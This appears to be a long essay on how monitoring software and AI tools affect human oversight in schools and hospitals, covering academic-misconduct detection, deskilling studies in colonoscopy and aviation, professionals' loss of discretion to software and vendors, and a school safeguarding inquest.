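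Universities sometimes gather this evidence but use it badly. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with the student's other work, but did not share some of that evidence or give sufficient reasons for its decision. The university later reconsidered and cleared the student. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a viva at which a student whose first language was not English mentioned looking up synonyms on Google. The panel took this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. A viva is a weak check on a detector if the detector's score influences how the panel interprets the answers. But the OIA has also rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted using AI, because the university had considered the viva, draft notes and written responses as well.

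A false reference is often better evidence than a score, because a teacher can look for the source and the student can produce it. In 2026 the Dutch Council of State cleared a student at the University of Groningen whose bibliography contained AI errors. The student had an earlier version without the errors and said ChatGPT had introduced them while reorganising the list. The university also believed AI had invented three references in the main text, but the judge searched for them himself and found a matching source for each, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). Two other students lost their cases. In Dubai, a court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references, as Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*.

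Teachers who don't use detectors can have the same difficulty proving a case. In spring 2026 an economics professor at Brown University set a take-home midterm, followed by a supervised final. Among the 59 students who took both, the average fell from 95.7 to 48.8. Many midterm papers had used the same convoluted proof, which ChatGPT also produced when the professor gave it his questions. Topaz and Bahl found a correlation of only 0.06 between students' two scores, compared with the 0.4 to 0.7 expected if something like exam nerves explained the drop. Yet they concluded that the scores could not identify who had cheated, and that a final on substantially different material could have produced the same pattern. The professor had good reason to distrust the midterm, but the scores did not justify punishing any particular student.

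### A review that staff completed

Staff on a large programming course at Purdue University managed to review hundreds of flagged students. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) built the software described in *Argus*, which checks the saved history of each student's code for programming features the course has not taught and for bursts of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute, which suggest pasting. Staff see a ranked list of students and can open the code behind each flag.

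Three members of staff reviewed the 300 students with the highest overall scores, plus any others who ranked in the top 150 on a single assignment. Each judged the students independently, and then the three met to agree. This took each of them about eight hours, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Going through a student's files without the software took upwards of ten minutes. They found too little evidence to pursue four of the 150 highest-scoring students. Some of those four had, for example, pasted text from the assignment sheet or seemed to have programmed before.

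The reviewers upheld flags against 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm. Those students averaged 61.9% on supervised written exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. The software also gave scores near zero to classes in 2020 and 2022, before AI coding assistants were widely available. These results are good evidence that it detects something real, but nobody knows how many of the 267 had broken the rules. The reviewers worked down a ranked list, so their agreement with the software about 146 of the top 150 could partly reflect automation bias. Still, a reviewer could point to the minute when dozens of lines appeared and ask the student to explain it, whereas a teacher with only an essay score has nothing so specific to ask about.

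Spending half an hour with each of the 267 students after the review would take more than another 130 hours, over five times as long as the review took.

### Neglected duty or impossible workload

The Iowa audit gives some support to the view that instructors neglected their duty. Most of them turned down an offer that would have saved them time, then left 86% of their alerts unreviewed, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation. The audit figures don't show why, but instructors may have wanted the recordings mainly as a deterrent, expected most flags to be false, or disliked the idea of another department policing their students.

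But there is better evidence that institutions assigned the work to people who had no time set aside for it. At the same university, using the same software, a department whose job was to review alerts checked more than 90% of them. The Purdue staff also completed their review, using software that made each case quick to check. ProctorU's cheaper service left the checking to instructors, who already had courses to teach. Some universities still do this. For example, Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* makes instructors responsible for reviewing flagged activity in context after an exam.

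The harm from not reviewing a proctoring flag depends on whether the instructor acts on it. If she ignores the flag, a student who cheated may go unpunished, which was the Iowa auditors' concern, but no honest student suffers. If she penalises a student without watching the recording, she has left the decision to the software. ProctorU's founder told Inside Higher Ed that this would be "unreasonable and unfair". The review rates do not show how often it happened.

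The main problem at Adelphi seems to have been confusion over whether the professor or the integrity office was supposed to decide, rather than lack of time. The professor met the student, and a group of faculty looked at the evidence on appeal. But the professor thought he was referring a suspicion to people who would judge it, while the integrity office treated his report as the judgement.

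## Whether supervisors lose the skill to judge for themselves

The child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County who overrode faulty risk scores had learned to assess reports before the county gave them a scoring tool. A supervisor who has used such a tool for years may find it harder to tell when the tool is wrong. People use "deskilling" to mean three different effects, and each needs different evidence.

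A supervisor who relies on a monitoring tool may lose the skill to judge for herself because she no longer practises it. To show this, researchers have to test the same people unaided before they start using the tool and again later, make sure they are trying both times, and compare them with similar people who never used it.

A supervisor may never gain the skill to judge for herself if software did the task while she was learning the job. Researchers can check for this by training some beginners with the tool and others without it, then testing them all unaided.

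A supervisor may instead keep the skill but stop using it. For example, a teacher who could spot a withdrawn student may not look because the software has raised no alert. Her performance should then recover soon after the school switches the software off, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. That study was of colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

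*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. For a trial the centres had joined, the system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

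| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

Detection with the AI on was about three percentage points lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared only days with the AI on and days with it off would instead conclude that the software raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had become worse.

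The drop may have mattered less to patients than it seems. In unaided colonoscopies, doctors found advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, at almost exactly the same rate before and after, so the growths they stopped finding seem to have been mostly less dangerous.

All 19 doctors began using the AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. The number rose because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The doctors' total workload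 may therefore have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study, but their patients may have changed in ways that the study's adjustments missed.

Chance could also have played a part. Before the AI was introduced, the five women among the doctors had a detection rate of 37.5% and the 14 men 25.2%. Afterwards, both groups were at 22.4%. That could mean the best performers had the most skill to lose, or that the women had an unusually good few months and then a more ordinary period.

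Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, which could reflect reduced effort but not a sudden loss of skill. The Polish study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been some guide to their effort.

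In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor with a reliable AI might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But if the Polish doctors did redirect their effort this way, it did not raise their detection rate, which was no higher with the AI on than before the AI arrived. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

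### When the AI is taken away

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), comes closer to testing for a lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

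| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any harm may wear off once the AI is removed, which would mean the doctors still had the skill but were not using it.

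The trial is inconclusive. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about a quarter in their odds of finding a polyp. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, which would have made them unlikely to become dependent on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed, and the whole group had gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where a drop like the Polish one might appear.

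A larger Japanese study is also reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 doctors for three years at a hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve there. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the finding but noted that the study covered one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The improvement could also have come from three years of ordinary practice.

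*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, reports from the same data that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of doctors working with it, and also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the AI distracted doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed. But if the letter is right, an overall detection rate can hold steady or rise while people become worse at finding what matters most.

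### Pilots who could fly but lost track

Some skills seem to survive disuse much better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automated systems turned off. Only two said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that indicates how to steer. Yet the pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact.

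The pilots had far more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which works out the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. All but one could still tune the older radio navigation equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

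The researchers also disabled the fault warnings without telling the pilots, then made instruments fail. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked it against the other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty reading until they had left their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because airlines train them on only a few familiar failures.

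Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. But all 16 recalled considerable training in radio navigation, and none had kept it up, so they had more likely lost the skill than never learned it. A 1971 study found the same pattern in people who had not flown for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated.

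The pilots' attention may also have made a difference. They reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Cockpit automation is meant partly to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight, and Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who use the time that way keep their skills. But the study had only 16 pilots, and inattentive people may navigate worse whatever equipment they have used.

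These pilots had become worse at following a situation, noticing that something did not fit, and finding out why, which are the skills a supervisor needs most.

### Seven years of accounting software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe an accounting firm whose staff discovered what they had forgotten only when their software was withdrawn. The software managed fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, for the firm's clients. This is difficult work in the country concerned, because companies have to calculate the assets' loss of value differently for their accounts and for tax, and the differences build up over the years. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly at the firm, and used them to work out how the skill had disappeared:

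1. Doing the work by hand was slow and difficult. Accountants could make it easier by practising, which took a long time, or the firm could buy software, which helped at once. The firm bought the software.
2. Accountants entered the figures and the software did the calculations. They paid less attention to the steps, to changes in tax law and to the results. One described checking the output at "an approximate level only".
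3. With so little practice, they forgot how to do the work themselves.
4. Going back to manual work would now have been harder than before, so they had more reason to depend on the software.
5. They had also become less able to judge its output. While it kept running, neither they nor their managers had much chance of noticing the loss.

After seven years the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT systems, and experienced accountants struggled to do the job without it. They now had every reason to try and still could not do it, so the problem was more than a lapse in effort. They were able to relearn the work by doing it, but this was laborious. One said that checking tax figures by hand in a spreadsheet had made the whole process clear to her.

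*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) covers a single firm and relies on people's memories instead of tests. It does not show that buying the software was a mistake. The accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. Seven years of saved work may well have been worth a difficult period of relearning.

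Losing a skill does harm only if someone still needs it. The accountants still had to answer for the tax reports, and a supervisor who has to catch a machine's errors needs enough skill to recognise them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise make the point about human oversight in general that a person can intervene only if she understands when action is needed.

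### Learning with software from the start

Beginners have no earlier skill to fall back on. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is something people supervising a coding agent have to do. The trial covered only one task, so it does not show that people who use AI would never learn these skills.

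The evidence from medical training is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better when working independently. This is the most direct evidence that monitoring software can train a skill, but the study included only six doctors, who may have differed in talent. The less experienced doctors in Norway did not keep a significant gain after losing the AI, although the researchers had expected them to. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, warned that trainees who wait for the AI's markings may never learn to search the bowel systematically.

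The difference between coding and colonoscopy may lie in what the software leaves for the learner to do. A coding assistant can give a finished answer, while the colonoscopy system marks a spot on the screen and the trainee still has to decide what it is. By the same reasoning, a new teacher could learn something from an alert that quotes a student's sentence, especially if she later hears how the case ended, but she would learn very little from a risk score with no explanation.

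### What teachers could lose

None of these studies tested teachers, so they can't show whether monitoring software has made any teacher less skilled. The skills that teachers might lose include noticing distress, sensing how a class is doing and knowing a student's writing, and software affects each one differently.

Monitoring software replaces little of what teachers do to notice distress. Few teachers read students' private messages before the software existed, and teachers still see their students in person. An experienced teacher is therefore more likely to stop looking for distress than to lose the ability to notice it. A new teacher might come to think of distress only in terms of the software's categories, and never learn to recognise it in a student who goes quiet.

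Reading a class means telling from faces, posture and noise who is lost, bored or about to cause trouble. A teacher watching a dashboard of thirty screens can't watch the students' faces at the same time. Following a room as it changes is also more like the pilots' navigation than their steering, so it may be one of the skills that fade. A teacher who uses the dashboard in one lesson out of five probably gets enough practice in the other four, but a trainee whose students always work on laptops may not.

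Teachers recognise a student's writing partly because they know the student, and even the best teacher has to build up that knowledge again with each new class. It could therefore be lost within a single school year. A detector need not cause this, since teachers still read the essays, and the teacher in Maine noticed the change in her student's style before she used a detector. Software that marked essays for teachers would be a greater threat. So would students' own use of AI, which leaves teachers with fewer examples of how their students really write, whether or not the school has a detector.

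Software could also give staff more practice. The Vancouver counsellor who said that alerts gave her a reason to meet unfamiliar students was getting extra experience of judging students face to face. An alert about a student who had seemed fine to a teacher can also show her something she missed and might otherwise never learn about. Automated marking might free several hours a week for talking to students. But these benefits depend on the school telling teachers how cases ended and leaving the spare hours free. The pilots' wandering minds also suggest that people do not always use freed time for the intended task.

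Schools could find out by regularly asking teachers to name the students they are worried about, and comparing their lists with students' answers to a confidential questionnaire. If the lists became less accurate after monitoring began but recovered soon after a school switched it off, teachers had kept the skill but stopped using it. If experienced teachers' lists stayed less accurate after the switch-off, they had probably lost some of the skill. If new teachers did worse than new teachers at similar schools without monitoring, and still did after the software was switched off, they had probably never gained it.

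## How decisions move from professionals to software, vendors and managers

A school counsellor can lose professional authority over what happens to her students even if she reads every alert attentively and judges distress as well as she ever did. Her school may buy software whose settings she did not choose, send its alerts to someone else, or require her to justify any disagreement with it.

### Discretion in front-line work

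In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as police officers, welfare workers and teachers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over the benefits and penalties those citizens receive. Rules don't cover every case, so these workers interpret them and invent routines to cope with pressure. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy. By this reasoning, a school that bans phones in effect allows them if its teachers don't enforce the ban.

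*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argues that computers have taken away much of the discretion that front-line staff in large agencies once had. One of its two main examples is the Dutch student grants office. Officials there used to know many of the applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. The office began installing computers in the mid-1960s, and automating each step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

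After 1986 most of the staff just typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own details, and the office started to become what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, where the people who design the software have the discretion. Somebody still has to interpret vague terms in the law, but a designer now does it once for everybody. Designers can get it wrong, and a Dutch court rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses.

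Front-line workers may keep more discretion than this history suggests, since those who cannot change the computer's decision may still be able to choose what to type in. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) cites studies in which inspectors found ways to protect their freedom of choice, and others in which discretion had become hidden instead of moving elsewhere.

Neither work is about schools. Bovens and Zouridis expected the change mainly in centralised organisations that process thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" rules, and left open whether it would happen in teaching. A school has fewer cases, they are less alike, and its duty to look after students can't be written as a formula. But a monitoring company has the scale and centralisation that a single school lacks. Gaggle's designers, for example, decide what counts as a sign of self-harm for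 far more children than any head teacher does.

### Four ways to lose a decision

Teachers can lose a decision without knowing there was one to make, because the software's settings determine what counts as a problem. Selwyn and Cumbo (2024), in *We've Tried to Keep the Beast on a Leash*, describe a training day at an Australian secondary school that had bought software to track what students did on their laptops. The head of learning told staff that if students had been asked to work and were not typing, they were not working. A history teacher might disagree, since reading and thinking are work too. Teachers could tell the software which websites belonged to a lesson, but most left the default settings alone. One said he had neither the time nor the need to update them. Most teachers therefore ended up using the company's definition of work, although nobody had ordered them to accept it.

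Alerts can also reach managers or the police before they reach the professional who knows the student. Gaggle's crisis counsellors may phone a family at night and tell the school the next day, and under Tennessee's law on threats of mass violence, some alerts go straight to the police. This can be right when the school counsellor is asleep and a student is in danger. But if the police have already arrested a student over a message that the school counsellor recognises as a joke, the counsellor can only argue against their decision.

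A third way is to let staff follow the software without giving a reason but require one when they override it. For example, hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval only to drop a report marked "mandatory". The county had good reason to add this check, since wrongly dropping a report could leave a child in danger. However, it made every disagreement with the tool more work, even when the worker was right. Workers still used their discretion and dropped about a third of the reports marked mandatory.

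Records can also weaken a professional's authority by making her disagreement with the software visible. A teacher who looked at a quiet student and decided that nothing was wrong used to leave no record of it. With monitoring software, a log may show that she closed an alert a minute after it arrived. Similarly, *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, reports that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on patients' stored images. Such a record can help an injured patient find out what went wrong. But people usually consult it after a mistake, so they see the warnings a doctor was wrong to reject and seldom the ones she was right to reject. Fear of a lawsuit was already the third most common source of stress in a survey of breast imaging specialists, affecting more than half of them.

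### What jurors make of a doctor who disagrees with AI

An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues suggests that this fear is justified. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how they asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. These are some of the results for the brain case:

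| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding, and its all-clears are sometimes wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants assigned much more blame when the AI had been right. This was partly reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist a better chance of finding the problem. But whether rejecting a warning is careless depends on how many warnings are false. If nine in ten were false, a radiologist would have to reject most of them to do the job properly. Bernstein says people are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it makes mistakes.

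Fear of blame therefore gives radiologists a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they doubt them. If a radiologist accepts a false warning, the patient faces further tests and worry, but a lawsuit is unlikely. If she rejects a true one, "this will be used against you", as the study's co-author Grayson Baird put it. Accepting an AI's all-clear gives her much less protection, since it reduced the share of participants siding with the patient only from 56% to 50%. Fear of blame should therefore lead to more errors of commission than of omission. However, the experiment measured what lay people thought of a written summary, not how radiologists behave or what a real jury would decide after hearing experts.

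Whether a radiologist reads a scan before the AI flags it also affects blame. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also examined it beforehand. A second reading takes time, but it seems to persuade people that the doctor used independent judgement.

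Disagreeing with AI does not always attract blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used a fictional case from earlier research in which a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI system. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults rated accepting it 5.45 on average and rejecting it 4.74. The gap was similar among 248 German physicians, the profession from which German courts appoint medical experts. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, Americans rated accepting and rejecting it about equally (5.16 and 5.03). Rejecting AI advice therefore seems fairly safe for a doctor who keeps to normal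 practice, but riskier for one who departs from both the advice and normal practice.

Nobody has run these experiments with teachers. But the usual response to a self-harm alert is probably to refer the student to a counsellor, so a teacher who closes one goes against both the software and normal practice. If the student later comes to harm, the parents will see that the teacher had a warning, and may not know that most such alerts are false. The safest course for the teacher is to refer every alert, which leaves the counsellor to make the decisions the teacher would have made.

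### A school where teachers kept their authority

The Australian school is the best counter-example. It is a Catholic school in Melbourne with around 1,400 students and 130 teachers. Selwyn and Cumbo call it Brookdale and the software Study-Screen to keep both anonymous. Over two years of fieldwork, the researchers watched training sessions and lessons and interviewed school leaders, ten classroom teachers and fifty students.

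Study-Screen shows the teacher a coloured square for each student, from green through orange to red, depending on whether the student's laptop activity looks like schoolwork. Its makers also promised a "distractibility index" and insights into learning. Teachers hardly used these features, and many did not use the software at all. A humanities teacher estimated that, of the five people in his staff room, one was enthusiastic about it and the other four probably just knew it existed. Another teacher preferred to rely on her own observations of who was distracted. The teachers who did use the software adapted it to their own styles. An arts teacher asked students with red squares questions to get them to refocus. The humanities teacher gave students a chance to admit what they were doing before he looked, and joked with a boy who was watching a basketball match.

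Teachers felt that the software left their professional judgement intact, and the school's leaders had worked to protect it. They told staff that using the software was optional, that it should start conversations with students instead of leading to punishment, and that nobody would use its data to evaluate their teaching. The leaders in charge of it were mid-career teachers who distrusted the company's claims, and one of them called the software "a blunt instrument".

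The kind of software also helped. A red square required no action, so a teacher could ignore it without explaining why, or check it by walking across the room. A mistake usually meant only that a student watched a video or had to answer an unexpected question. A suicide alert sent to a teacher who is not with the student has none of these advantages. Brookdale shows that schools can monitor students without weakening teachers' authority over their lessons, but it is a poor guide to cases where mistakes can do serious harm and the school expects an answer to every alert.

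The school itself lost some control to the company. When staff asked how the AI made its decisions, the company replied that this was commercial information. It also kept most of the detailed data, which the school had to request. The head of learning admitted that the school had never found out who owned the data. He had said earlier that the school did not monitor students at home, but when the company offered a way to watch them take tests there during a period of remote teaching, the school switched it on.

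The teachers' position was also less secure than it felt. Study-Screen kept recording the lessons of teachers who ignored it, and the principal's dashboard could display the results. Only the leaders' promise kept those records out of teachers' annual reviews. A new principal could drop that promise and would already have the records.

### Schools with guides instead of teachers

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, has gone much further in reassigning teachers' work. Its students spend about two hours a day learning core subjects from software and the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. The adults who look after them are called guides. Fortune (2026) reports that Alpha has more than 1,200 students. According to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026), Alpha planned to grow from a dozen campuses to about 50 this school year,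 and pays guides at least $100,000 a year.

Guides at Alpha decide how to motivate and encourage students and how to run workshops. They do not plan academic lessons or grade homework. *‘What if I told you this school had no teachers?’*, a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, found that guides need a bachelor's degree, but it need not be in education. Jennifer Gabler, a parent who is happy with the school, told CNN it has a strong policy of "zero teaching" by its staff. When a student is stuck, she said, the guide encourages them to work it out, often with YouTube or a Google search. Alpha says students also have access to reading specialists and to human teachers for handwriting.

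IBTimes UK's *Are Traditional Teachers Obsolete?* reports that the US education secretary, Linda McMahon, has said Alpha is not replacing teachers, because "there is a teacher there who is monitoring". But monitoring does little good if the person doing it cannot step in. WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) reports that a 404 Media investigation found poorly constructed AI-generated lessons and illogical multiple-choice questions at Alpha. A guide who notices a bad question can presumably report it, but the job does not include teaching the point properly or marking the answer. Gabler likes the guide system, but she also thinks there is still a place for a teacher who understands the material and can help when needed.

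Guides can have great influence over students, and a good salary, without the authority to decide what students learn or judge whether they have learned it. A parent who reviewed the school after a year there, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, argues that it is not really teacher-free and that guides are very important. That may well be true, since an adult who gets a bored child to work can change the child's life, and guides' pay suggests that the school values them.

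Officials have been reluctant to accept this division of work in publicly funded schools. The Texas Tribune (2026), with ProPublica, investigated Alpha's attempts to open charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, in six states. Officials in all six worried about the role of teachers, and one in Utah feared that instructors would act more like "a life coach". Only Arizona approved the application. Alpha had predicted that 65% of students there would be proficient in English after a year and 60% in maths, but the preliminary state results were 28% and 10%. The company says that students at its private schools learn twice as fast as their peers, although experts point out that those schools can select students who were likely to do well anyway. The Arizona results are a reason to want an adult with the power to change the teaching if it isn't working, although they do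 not show that teachers would have done better with the same students.

### Scoring attention from video

Some tools also estimate how engaged students are by analysing their faces or movements on video. EdTech Magazine's *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes* (2026), a trade article, recommends that when the software suggests a student is in difficulty, the teacher should check the information, consider other explanations and talk to the student. A Microsoft manager quoted in the article says that AI should not be the only basis for important decisions about students.

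Under this arrangement the teacher may decide what a low score means and what to do about it, but not what counts as engagement. A student looking at the ceiling may be bored or working out a sum. A teacher in the room has a good chance of telling which, while someone who sees only the score, or only the webcam picture, has much less evidence.

Former students of Alpha describe something similar in *FOURTH REPORT* (Riley, 2026), which is based on interviews with them. One says that software flagged students whose eyes moved away from the screen. Another says that it tracked their facial expressions and that staff outside the United States watched them through their computers. That student felt like "a lab rat" and didn't feel that anyone cared about their learning. Students could also easily fool the software by jiggling the mouse, which it registered as thinking. Alpha's co-founder MacKenzie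 Price has confirmed that the school looks for "anti-patterns", which she described as improper ways of using its apps. But Riley is a critic of the school, his interviewees are anonymous, and he notes that practices vary between campuses. The accounts are good evidence of how monitoring felt to some students, but not of how most students feel.

Students at Brookdale were much less troubled. Many assumed the school could already see what they did on its laptops, and they knew a teacher busy on her own laptop was probably not watching theirs. This may be partly because the person watching them was usually a teacher they knew, who could ask what they were doing and listen to the answer. Brookdale's system was also milder, and Riley spoke only to people who had left Alpha.

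### When less discretion is fairer

Professional discretion can also be unfair. The Dutch grants officials gave some women less money than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis point out that how an applicant travels to the office does not affect a computer's decision. They also cite research in similar agencies which found that decisions complied with the law much better when expert systems fully supported them.

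Students can suffer from arbitrary treatment too. At Brookdale, whether a student got into trouble for playing a game depended on the teacher. "Some might check, some might not care," one student said. A rule that required the same response to every red square would remove that difference, along with any tendency for teachers to be harder on students they disliked.

Monitoring software would not necessarily treat students equally. Students at Brookdale who owned a second device could use it without being monitored, so stricter monitoring would have mainly affected those who had only a school laptop. A flawed definition of work would also apply to every student in every lesson, whereas an unfair teacher affects only her own classes. Students can argue with a teacher about her decision, but they have nobody to argue with about a software threshold that a company regards as a commercial secret.

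Limiting discretion makes most sense where a school can write the whole rule down, such as how many unexplained absences should lead to a call home. It makes least sense for recognising a cry for help. Even a good rule produces some wrong results, so somebody needs the power to change them. After the Dutch grants office automated its ordinary decisions, it kept a few officials with discretion to deal with students' objections.

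## Who is answerable when monitoring fails

When monitoring fails and a student comes to harm, the family will want to know who should have prevented it. This can be hard to establish, because the person who chose the software may not have set it up, and the people who receive its alerts may have no authority to act on them. Three cases have left enough public evidence to trace the decisions from one person to the next. They led to an inquest in England, a state investigation in Maryland and a federal lawsuit in Kansas.

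### A filter that staff believed was working

Frankie Thomas was an autistic girl who attended Stepping Stones, a special school in Surrey. She died by suicide in September 2018, aged 15. For months she had been able to look at material about self-harm and suicide on a school laptop and iPad. Her parents closely supervised her internet use at home, and her mother had asked staff to monitor it at school.

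English coroners write Regulation 28 reports to prevent further deaths. In *A Regulation 28 Report*, the coroner Karen Henderson found that the computers at Frankie's school had a security system, but the safeguarding leads, who were responsible for child protection, did not monitor it. The iPads had no security system. Frankie seldom attended more than one lesson a week, and staff left her alone the rest of the time, although she had an official plan for the support she needed. On the day she died, she had an iPad for more than two hours unsupervised.

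Staff who gave evidence had believed that the software was protecting students. According to BBC News' *Frankie Thomas*, the business manager, who had joined four months before Frankie's death, thought a filter covered the whole network. He learned only later that nobody had set it up properly, and he told the inquest that the school seemed to have known of problems with it the year before. A music teacher thought the iPads had filtering software, and also tried to look over Frankie's shoulder when she used one. The inquest heard that if he had known the truth, no student would have used an iPad unsupervised. When the inquest ended, BBC News reported that the former head had said the filter, which an outside IT company provided, could not have been working.

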